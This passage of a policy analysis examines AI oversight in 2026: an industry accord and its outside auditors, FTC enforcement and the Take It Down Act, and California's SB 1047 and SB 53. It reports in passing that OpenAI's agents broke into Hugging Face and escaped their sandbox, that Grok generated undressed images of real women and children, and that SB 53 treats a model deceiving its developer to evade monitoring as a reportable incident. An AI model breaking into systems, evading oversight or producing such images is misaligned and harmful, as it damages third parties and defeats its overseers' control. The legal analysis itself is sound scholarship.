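Companies have good reasons to redact some specific details from the reports. A report that explained exactly how a model got into another company's systems would show the next attacker how to do it. But "confidential" covers more than "dangerous", and a company could apply it to an embarrassing email as easily as to a security flaw. Anthropic's word "narrow" is reassuring only if someone outside Anthropic can judge whether a particular redaction is narrow.

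If an evaluator finds a flaw, delaying its report by a few weeks gives the company time to fix the flaw before criminals learn of it. The delay could also push the report past a product launch, too late for customers deciding whether to use the model. OpenAI can request a delay, and the evaluator can in principle refuse, but it may find refusing difficult if it hopes to keep its access.

The agreed scope of an assessment can limit what its report covers. An assessor who has agreed to study deception, for example, has no particular reason to look at how the company secures its test environments. Hiring four organizations with different specialties reduces the risk of missing a problem, but one could still fall outside all four scopes.

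### The case for self-policing

*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, and that the vice president praised this approach on the day of the signing. Trump also gave a practical reason for it, telling reporters that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex.

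He has a point about government inspectors, since few agencies have many people who could examine a frontier model. But the same difficulty applies to the outside auditors on whom the accord relies. If they cannot understand the models, the third layer is useless. If they can, the models' complexity is a reason to give them better access and a weak argument against having them report to the government.

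House Speaker Mike Johnson offered a different defense, telling reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative solutions in an earlier report by a House task force on AI. This argument supports leaving technical tests out of a statute more than it supports having no statute. A legislature that wrote detailed tests into law in 2024 would probably have regretted it by now, but a law requiring the accord's four layers, which include an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee, would not need rewriting each time models improved.

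The companies spoke mostly about trust. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "safety is how trust is earned", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended. The companies have a commercial reason to want that trust, because businesses are reluctant to buy agents that might break into a stranger's computer. Zuckerberg also called the accord "a start". Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had been calling for slower development, was more guarded. Rugaber and colleagues report that he said the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

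The four layers contain nothing about pace. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Critics object that the companies wrote the principles and will hire the auditors. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, thinks this kind of arrangement cannot work on its own. In remarks to NPR that Duball quotes, Pascal called for "robust legal liability", regulation and a change to the developers' race, whose burdens fall on the American people. The argument is that a developer that delays a model to fix its controls bears all the losses from the delay, while most of the harm from a bad release falls on others. Even if an internal team reports the danger accurately, the company can overrule it because a competitor is about to launch.

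Pascal is probably right that audits alone will not change that calculation. They could still make liability more effective, because a company that has received a written warning from its auditor will find it harder to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the harm. For that reason, a company's lawyers may prefer an auditor who puts little in writing.

### What would make an audit independent

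The complaint that companies hire their own auditors needs qualifying, because companies also choose and pay their financial auditors. That system failed badly at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other work, which gave it good reason not to offend Enron's management. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which left companies paying for their audits but added safeguards, most of which the accord lacks.

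| Question | Financial audit of a listed US company | Outside audit under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires the auditor? | A board committee of independent directors | The company, with no rule about who inside it decides |
| What is the yardstick? | Published accounting and auditing standards | The company's own intentions, until minimum standards exist |
| Can the auditor sell the client other services? | The law forbids many of them | No limit |
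| Who inspects the auditor? | A board that Congress created for the purpose | Nobody |
| Who sees the result? | Anyone, because the company publishes the auditor's opinion | The company and its board committee |

Some of these gaps would be easy to close. The accord already provides for an independent board committee, and the companies could let that committee choose, pay and dismiss the auditor. They could also publish a short annual opinion stating what the auditor examined, what it concluded and whether management withheld anything. Like a financial auditor's opinion, it need not reveal security details.

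Few organizations can evaluate a frontier model, whereas listed companies can choose among many accounting firms. METR now works inside two of the six signatories, which usefully lets it compare their practices, but a quarrel with one company could make others wary of inviting it in. An AI evaluator that loses access to a leading developer may also lose much of what it studies, while an accounting firm that loses one client has others.

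Financial auditors can also show disapproval by qualifying their opinion or refusing to give one, and investors and regulators know how to react. An AI auditor similarly needs the right to disclose that the company has ignored a serious finding, and someone outside the company needs the power to respond. METR's right to publish at Anthropic provides part of that disclosure right, but under the accord nobody outside the company has the power to respond.

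Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners shows a kind of independence that a company cannot supply by itself. Examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot choose them or dismiss them when they find something wrong. Anthropic invited METR in, and the accord would not prevent Anthropic from ending the arrangement and hiring someone else.

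## What the Federal Trade Commission can enforce: truthful claims and image removal

The White House accord assigned no agency to enforce it. But a company that advertised an outside audit it never had could still be breaking federal law, because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Congress added that ban in 1938, and it covers claims by AI companies as well as those by other businesses.

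The FTC can enforce Section 5 against nearly every kind of business, but it can rarely seek a fine for a first violation. Since May 2026 it has also enforced the removal duty in the Take It Down Act. That duty covers only intimate images, and the FTC can seek a fine for a first violation.

### Deceptive or unfair

Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, a company's claim (a "representation"), silence or conduct counts as deceptive when it would probably mislead a reasonable customer in that situation and is also material. The FTC (2016) explains "material" as likely to affect what consumers do or decide about a product.

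The Commission need not show that the company meant to mislead anyone. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) acknowledged in comments to the agency that the Commission also need not show that a particular consumer was deceived by the claim. According to an outline of FTC law by Fair (2019), it need not show actual injury either.

The FTC can find a practice unfair even if the company made no claim about it. By statute, the practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid, and any benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh that injury. This resembles a duty of care, but the threshold for injury is higher. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1980, emotional harm alone ordinarily does not count as substantial, so the agency would have a weaker case against a chatbot that makes a teenager miserable than against one that leads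 to a hospital visit.

### When a broken safety promise becomes unlawful

Suppose a company's website says, "From March 1 our chatbot will refer every teenager who mentions suicide to a crisis line." This is a representation because it makes a factual claim about how the product behaves. It is material because parents choosing a chatbot for a 15-year-old would probably care about it. Whether it is likely to mislead depends on what the company does and when.

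If the company never built the feature, the sentence is false from March 1 and the case is easy. If the company removed the feature in June but left the sentence on its website, the sentence becomes deceptive in June. The FTC's 1983 statement lists "failure to perform promised services" among the practices it has found deceptive. A feature that works 97 times in 100 is harder to judge. The company would argue that no reasonable person expects software to be perfect, but the Commission could hold the company to its use of the word "every".

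The company might also delete the sentence in June. The sentence would then no longer mislead new customers, but parents who signed up in April relied on the old promise. The FTC brought a similar case in 2004 against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program. It charged Gateway with renting out personal information that its privacy policy had promised not to share, and with applying a rewritten policy to data it had already collected.

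A statement like "We believe teenagers deserve a safe chatbot" carries much less legal risk for a company than a specific promise, because nobody can show it to be false. Section 5 therefore gives companies a reason to promise less or to make vaguer promises.

The commitments in the accord fall in between. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the FTC can enforce them. That is probably right once a promise reaches customers. The signatories made their promises beside the president, and the FTC would have to show that those promises were likely to affect consumers' decisions. This would be much easier to prove if a company repeated the promise in its sales material.

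### What a first violation costs

For a first violation of Section 5, the FTC can usually get little more than an order to stop. It can bring the case before its own administrative judge or ask a federal court for an injunction. It used to recover consumers' money through those court cases, until the Supreme Court held unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the injunction provision does not allow this. To get refunds for ordinary deception, the FTC must now complete an administrative case, then sue and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

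The FTC can usually seek fines only after a company violates a final order. The company can then owe up to $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing failure counts separately. The main exceptions are for a company that knew the Commission had already found the same practice unlawful in a contested case, or that knowingly broke a specific trade rule, though no trade rule deals with AI safety promises.

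The company that failed to provide the crisis referrals it promised would therefore probably settle without admitting wrongdoing and pay only the agreed amount. FTC orders typically last 20 years, and the company could face civil penalties if it broke a similar promise during that time.

### Cases over AI products

In September 2024 the FTC announced actions against five companies as part of Operation AI Comply. According to the law firm Reed Smith, agency staff said that three of the five cases involved deceptive business opportunities, an old kind of fraud that now used AI as a selling point. DoNotPay, another of the five companies, sold subscriptions to what it called a robot lawyer. The Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the product's work matched a human lawyer's.

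| Company | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid | The pharmacy chain unfairly used facial recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as likely shoplifters | December 2023: five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance |
| DoNotPay | False claims that its AI could replace a lawyer | January 2025: final order and a payment of $193,000 |
| Evolv | False claims about how well its AI scanners found weapons, including in schools | November 2024: settlement letting some schools cancel their contracts |
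| Workado | A claim of 98% accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text, when a test on general content found 53% | 2025: order requiring evidence for such claims |
| Rytr | Its writing tool could produce false customer reviews | December 2024: ban on offering review-writing services, which the FTC set aside a year later |

Of these cases, Evolv comes closest to a broken safety promise, because schools bought its scanners to keep weapons out. But the FTC acted on Evolv's claims about the scanners. It would have had a much harder time using the deception test against a company that sold an equally poor scanner but advertised it modestly and accurately.

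AI companies have little settled law to follow. TechFreedom, a technology policy group, found that none of the Commission's AI consumer protection cases appeared to have produced a decision on the merits (TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026)). Companies settle, so the agency has not had to defend its legal theories before a judge.

### Rytr and the maker of a tool

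The Rytr case matters most for AI platforms because the company had not deceived anyone itself. The FTC alleged in its complaint that Rytr's tool could write detailed, genuine-sounding reviews with little user effort, and that some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of them. It argued that Rytr had given others the means to deceive and that offering the service was unfair. The two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

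Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. That July, the administration told the FTC in its AI Action Plan to review its past orders and, where appropriate, undo those that burdened AI innovation too heavily. The Commission set aside the Rytr order on December 22, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025).

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* identifies at least three situations in which a supplier can be liable for a customer's deception: the supplier wrote the deceptive marketing material, the product is inherently deceptive, or the supplier knows or has reason to know that the buyer will use the product to break the law. The complaint against Rytr fit none of these and did not allege that anyone had published a false review. On unfairness, the Commission found that the original complaint did not adequately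 allege likely injury and asserted without evidence that the service had little or no legitimate use.

The legal reasoning is fairly persuasive. Ferguson objected in his dissent that the theory would equally condemn the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones. But an AI operator, unlike a pencil maker, can often see what its customers write. The knowledge test therefore leaves operators exposed to liability if their own records show what users are doing, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend keeping fewer records.

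After the summer of 2026, Ferguson took a tougher line on AI agents. At a Reuters event on September 25, he rejected the idea that companies could blame the agent, saying that "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan presents this as part of a shift in the administration's message on liability. But it is consistent with the Rytr dissent, because Rytr's customers decided what to do with its product, whereas OpenAI was running its own agents when they broke into Hugging Face.

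### Information orders and subpoenas

The FTC can also make companies answer questions. In 2023 it sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, over possible harm to people's reputations and data. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz was struck by the demand's focus on marketing. The FTC wanted every advertisement or public statement about the accuracy of OpenAI's products, and everything the company had told the public about their risks.

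In September 2025, the FTC voted 3–0 to order Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information on how their companion chatbots interact with children and teenagers (Swift and Miller, 2025, *Google, Meta, OpenAI, others hit by US FTC investigative demand over chatbots*). According to the FTC, the questions covered how the companies reduce harm to children, what they tell parents, how they enforce age limits, and what they do with personal information from conversations.

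The Commission issued these orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. These studies normally lead to a report, which can take years. Similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 led to a staff report in September 2024.

A law enforcement investigation followed in 2026. It was already under way when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, if a senior FTC official's account to reporters is accurate. The official said Ferguson had concerns about the companies before the attack, which then added urgency (Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) also dates the investigation to earlier in the year. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation on September 30, the day after the accord.

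On October 14 the FTC sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi first reported for Axios in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and sought marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Curi's account, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

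The FTC could use the marketing materials to compare what the companies told customers about safety with what their employees knew. Without a misleading claim or omission, the agency would need to prove unfairness, which requires showing substantial injury to consumers. It has brought cases against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect consumers' data, and those cases are probably its best precedent if the agents reached personal information.

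The official also named METR, the nonprofit evaluator, among the organizations that would receive demands. METR is more likely to be a witness than a defendant, because Section 5 generally applies only to for-profit organizations. Anthropic and OpenAI had used METR to investigate their incidents, and its reports could become evidence against them. That risk may affect how companies choose their next auditors.

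In April 2026, Ferguson told lawmakers that the FTC would use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims and AI-assisted fraud but should not become an "all-purpose AI regulator" (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). Congress may give the agency more to do anyway, since several child safety bills would rely on it for enforcement.

### The statement on "truthful outputs"

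The president has also tried to use Section 5 against state AI laws. In a December 2025 order on those laws, Trump directed the FTC, among other measures, to explain when Section 5 preempts state laws that require changes to "the truthful outputs of AI models". Jung (2026), a lawyer at TechFreedom, gives the deadline as March 11, 2026, and argues that the FTC has limited power to preempt state law.

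The Commission missed the deadline. In July it published a proposal, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and took comments until July 31. It does not appear to have issued a final version by early December, so it has only partly done what the order asked.

The argument assumes that AI companies have led users to expect accurate answers that serve the users' own objectives. A company that secretly steers its model toward another goal, such as an ideological one, may therefore be deceiving them. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that ordinary errors caused by technical limits would not count as deception, though misleading claims about how often they occur might. A company could avoid liability by disclosing its model's aims, but a disclosure "buried in terms of service" might not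 be enough.

The FTC's main example of a state law at risk of preemption is Colorado's AI Act. The FTC reasons that a developer facing liability for discriminatory outcomes might alter its model's answers without telling users, and that complying with state law would be no defense to a deception claim. In its announcement, the FTC said that such a law is "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicts with federal regulation.

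This conflict is hard to demonstrate because, as Arnold & Porter points out, state requirements on transparency, risk management or discrimination can arguably coexist with truthful disclosure. A developer could change its model to satisfy Colorado's law and disclose the change. The FTC might answer that such changes are hard to disclose fully, but that difficulty is at least as good a reason to improve disclosures as to displace the state law. A critique published by Tech Policy Press concludes that the proposal makes no meaningful argument for preemption and instead sets out an aggressive theory for regulating models.

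The other main objection is free speech. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". The FTC would probably reply that it is policing misleading commercial claims, not editorial choices. That reply works when a company advertises neutrality and secretly trains for something else. It is weaker when the supposed promise is only implied, because the FTC would have to decide both what the company promised and which answers are accurate.

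### Taking down an image

The Take It Down Act leaves much less to argue about. Since May 19, 2026, a covered platform has had to run a process through which people can report intimate images of themselves that someone published without their consent. It must also explain that process clearly and conspicuously. The rest happens in steps:

1. The person shown, or someone authorized to act for them, sends a written request. It needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement of a good-faith belief that its publication was not consensual, and contact details.
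2. The platform removes the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours of receiving the valid request.
3. Within the same 48 hours, the platform makes reasonable efforts to find and remove any known identical copies.

The last step covers only identical copies, so if someone crops the picture and posts it again, the victim may have to send another request. The FTC (2026) suggests giving each request a confirmation number and sending victims updates. According to the National Law Review, it has also urged platforms to accept requests from people without accounts, since the person in a picture may never have used the site.

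A covered platform is a website, online service or app that serves the public and primarily provides a forum for content from its users. Congress also included services that publish, host or make available nonconsensual intimate images in the regular course of business. It excluded email, broadband providers, and sites that mostly carry material their owners selected, where any user comments are secondary. So a newspaper's website is exempt even if readers can comment on the articles.

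Because the Act treats a failure to comply as a breach of an FTC trade rule, platforms face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, even without an earlier order against them. If a court counted each ignored request separately, 100 of them could cost a platform about $5.3 million, which might put a small forum out of business but would barely affect Meta.

The Act also makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images, whether real or AI-made. The criminal ban took effect when Trump signed the law on May 19, 2025, as the IAPP explains. The maximum prison sentence is two years when the image shows an adult and three when it shows a minor.

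### The Grok images

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X replied to photographs of women, and in some cases children, by asking the chatbot Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok, made by xAI, which also owned X, posted the edited pictures in the same public threads. On January 9, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and on January 14 it said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

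The Act did not cover many of these pictures. Its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexually explicit conduct, so a fake picture of a colleague in a bikini does not qualify, even if it is humiliating. An AI-made image must also be one that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one.

For images that did qualify, the Act reached three parties very differently.

| Party | In January 2026 | Since May 19, 2026 |
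|---|---|---|
| The person who asked for the image | A crime to publish it knowingly, but not merely to make it | The same |
| X, which hosted the image | No duty under the Act to remove it | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request |
| Grok, which generated the image | No duty under the Act to refuse | Still no duty to refuse |

The user's position is less clear than the table suggests, because Grok's account posted the picture. A prosecutor would argue that someone who makes a request in a public thread knows the answer will appear there, and so uses the service to publish it. That seems right, but a defendant could argue that xAI did the publishing. A user who generated the same image privately and kept it would not violate the Act. (Other federal laws cover sexual images of children, including some that nobody has shared.)

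X provides a forum for users' content, so it is a covered platform. Victims can now make it remove an image, whether a person or a chatbot posted it. They could not do this under the Act in January, because the platform duties took effect four months later. A removal duty also works poorly for this kind of episode, because each victim has to find the image first, and Grok could make another in seconds.

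Nothing in the Act would have required xAI to build Grok differently. To charge the company as a publisher, prosecutors would have to prove that it knowingly published a particular image, which is difficult when software answers requests automatically. A standalone image generator with no public gallery might not be a covered platform.

Section 5 might apply to the tool even though the Act does not. The FTC has already treated publishing intimate images without consent as unfair, in its 2015 settlement with Craig Brittain, who ran a "revenge porn" website. The injury to a woman in a fake nude picture is substantial, and she cannot avoid it by declining to use Grok. The FTC would have to weigh that harm against the benefits of offering an image editor without a block on undressing people. xAI has announced such a block, which suggests that the company could keep most of the editor's benefits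 without the harm. The Rytr order would be less of an obstacle here, since Grok's outputs appeared in public and xAI could see them.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission began by sending reminder letters to Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, X and others the week before the deadline, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. It also opened a website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where people can report platforms that fail to remove images or have no process for removal requests.

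The day after the deadline, the FTC warned 12 "nudify" sites, which use AI to undress people in photographs. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply* (2026) quotes the letters' instruction to "immediately come into compliance". The FTC added that it had not formally determined that any of the sites had broken the law.

In the letters, staff treated tools for making images as possible covered platforms, which shows how broadly the agency reads the Act. But staff complained about missing removal processes, such as the lack of any way to request removal of images on the site. A nudify site could add a request form, answer every request within 48 hours, and continue to generate fake nude images of strangers without violating the removal provision.

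### Objections to the 48-hour rule

While Congress was considering the Take It Down Act, civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned that people would misuse it to remove lawful material. The act has no provision for posters to contest a removal or for lawsuits over knowingly false notices, both of which the US copyright takedown system allows. Trump added to the concern in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself too, saying that nobody was treated worse online than he was.

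Supporters can reply that the Act covers a narrow category. A post calling the president a liar contains no intimate image, so a platform can quickly reject a request to remove it. The signature and good-faith statement should also deter some false requests. This reply is good for political criticism but weaker for lawful nudity, because an adult performer's consensual video looks just like the material the Act covers, and a platform may have no way to check who consented. Congress also exempted matters of public concern from the crime of publishing an image of an adult, but not from the removal duty.

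Platforms are likely to remove too much because they risk a $53,088 penalty for wrongly leaving an image up but are protected from lawsuits if they remove a lawful one in good faith. With thousands of requests and 48 hours to decide, deleting every reported image costs less than reviewing each one, especially for a site without lawyers. The counterargument is that delay harms the victim, because an image can spread to other sites within hours and removing the original then does little good, whereas a platform can restore a lawful image it deleted by mistake.

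That reply would be stronger if the Act gave posters a way to ask for removed pictures to be restored. Congress could add an appeal after removal and a penalty for knowingly false removal requests, while keeping the 48-hour deadline for platforms to act.

Congress exempted email from the law but not private messaging, and the FTC includes messaging among the services the law may cover, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*. A company that runs an end-to-end encrypted service cannot search for a reported picture, because only the sender and recipient can read a message. Critics fear that companies will weaken their encryption, or scan pictures on users' phones, to avoid fines.

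The Act's wording gives encrypted messaging companies some protection. A valid removal request must include enough information to locate the image, and a company need only make reasonable efforts to remove known copies. A company can plausibly argue that it does not know of a copy it cannot read. But the Act has no exemption for encryption, so a company that relies on this argument needs the FTC, or eventually a court, to agree.

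## California's SB 1047 and SB 53: from reasonable care to published safety plans

The FTC usually needs a misleading claim or a substantial injury before it can act against an AI company. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that could have been enforced without either. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In 2025 he signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to write their own safety plans and allows penalties for not following them.

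### What SB 1047 asked of developers

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. These cost thresholds excluded universities and most startups.

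The bill was about "critical harm", which came in four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity

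Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training a model, a developer would have been required by SB 1047 to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to describe the developer's tests and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request.

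A "full shutdown" meant halting training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. The bill did not require companies that publish their models' weights to halt copies that others had downloaded, which the companies cannot recall.

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training and evaluation. The developer judged for itself whether it met these conditions and did not need an official's approval before release.

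From January 2026, each developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior officer would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

SB 1047 gave courts four factors to consider when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the protocol compared with those of developers with similar models, and how rigorously the developer investigated risks. None was conclusive. A developer could be faulted for a poor protocol as well as for not following a good one.

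The attorney general could have sued for damages or a court order. The state could also have sought a penalty if a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or if it posed an imminent threat to public safety, even before any harm occurred. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

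### The veto

ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* quotes Wiener calling the bill a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made. That was true of testing and protecting model weights, which the companies had promised at the White House in 2023. They had not promised to undergo yearly audits, have a shutdown capability, or pay a share of their training costs.

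Supporters could also argue that no one should have to wait for an injury before going to court when that injury could be mass death.

Many opponents thought the danger was imaginary. According to Mission Local, eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", and some technology leaders called them "science fiction". OpenAI's leadership also opposed the bill. After the summer of 2026, two of the eight members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret their opposition. Khanna explained that Congress should regulate AI instead of the states.

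Developers of open models had a more substantial objection. The bill's duties extended to some modified copies of a model, including copies that others had combined with other software. A company that published its weights would therefore have had to consider what strangers might do with them, even though it could not monitor or prevent that use. Supporters could answer that the bill required only reasonable care, but a cautious lawyer might still have advised keeping the weights private.

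Newsom gave a different reason for his veto. He wrote in his veto message that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill "could give the public a false sense of security" (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill did not consider whether a company was using its model in a high-risk setting.

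This is a fair criticism of any law that measures danger by computing power, but it is an odd reason to prefer SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 drops the $100 million cost test but reserves its heavier duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. As a result, a small company with a dangerous model has lighter duties under SB 53, which Newsom signed, than it would have had under SB 1047, which he vetoed.

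After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 became the basis for SB 53. A California Assembly analysis called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Legislators narrowed it further before it reached Newsom, removing a requirement for outside audits and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

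### SB 53, duty by duty

The main duty falls on large frontier developers, those above the revenue threshold. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its frontier models, according to the statute as quoted in Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers*. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight.

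The company must describe its "approach" to each subject, but the law does not set a minimum. For instance, a company could apparently write that it consults outside assessors when it sees fit. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with its reasons.

All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the report covers the model's capabilities, its intended or restricted uses, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers also include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment.

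A model can do harm before its release, as the break-ins of 2026 showed. Large developers must therefore send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The public cannot read them.

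The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents. The National Law Review gives the deadlines as 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Regulatory Oversight (2025), a law firm's blog, summarizes the kinds of incident that count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results
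- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside certain tests, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last can apply before anyone is hurt.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not silence or punish a covered employee who reports a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. SB 1047 would also have protected contractors and unpaid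 advisers who worked on critical risks. Under SB 53, an engineer who notices that a test machine has internet access, but whose job doesn't involve these risks, may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not misstate their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. These rules overlap with the FTC's ban on deception, but California does not have to show that the claim mattered to consumers, and it can seek a penalty for a first violation.

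The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The penalty covers four failures: failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own framework.

The civil penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model has several duties but faces no civil penalty for breaching them. The section also does not explain how to count violations. If a promised safeguard is missing for 90 days, a court might find one violation or 90. Even for the smallest company subject to the penalty, with revenue just over $500 million, a single violation costs at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

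### A weak plan kept and a strong plan broken

SB 53 is unusual in that the state enforces a document the company wrote. If a large developer puts one of its 2023 White House promises in its California framework, it must then keep the promise or publish a change and explain why.

Suppose two large developers are each about to release a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. Company A's framework requires its staff to run internal tests and its chief executive to consider the results. The staff run the tests, which show that the model gives substantial help. The chief executive briefly considers the results and releases the model.

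Company B's much stricter framework requires two outside laboratories to clear every model before release. Company B waits for both on 11 releases in a row. On the twelfth, one laboratory is late, and Company B releases the model with only one clearance. The second laboratory clears the model a week later.

| | Company A: weak plan, followed | Company B: strong plan, broken once |
|---|---|---|
| Under SB 53 | No penalty for the release, if the framework covers every required subject and the company describes the risk honestly | A penalty of up to $1 million |
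| Under SB 1047 | Probably a violation, because the tests had revealed a serious danger and the safeguards did not address it | The lapse would count against the company, but its strict plan and the favorable result would count for it |

SB 53 can penalize a company that behaved better than a competitor if it promised more in its published safety plan and fell short. Like the FTC's ban on deception, the law gives companies a reason to promise little and to word their promises vaguely.

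Company A would still have some reasons to avoid a weak framework. It would have to publish a summary of its alarming test results when it released the model, and journalists, customers and legislators could read it. A family suing over a later attack could use the weak framework as evidence of carelessness. Competitors' frameworks are also public, so a company with an unusually weak one will stand out. These pressures work less well if all the companies lower their standards together.

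KQED reports that the latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain red lines. Competition is a more likely cause than SB 53, but the law did nothing to prevent these changes.

A company's own safety threshold can still change what it does. In August 2026, according to Fortune, OpenAI announced that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company said it had paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. SB 53 makes it riskier for a company to ignore such a threshold once it is in the company's framework.

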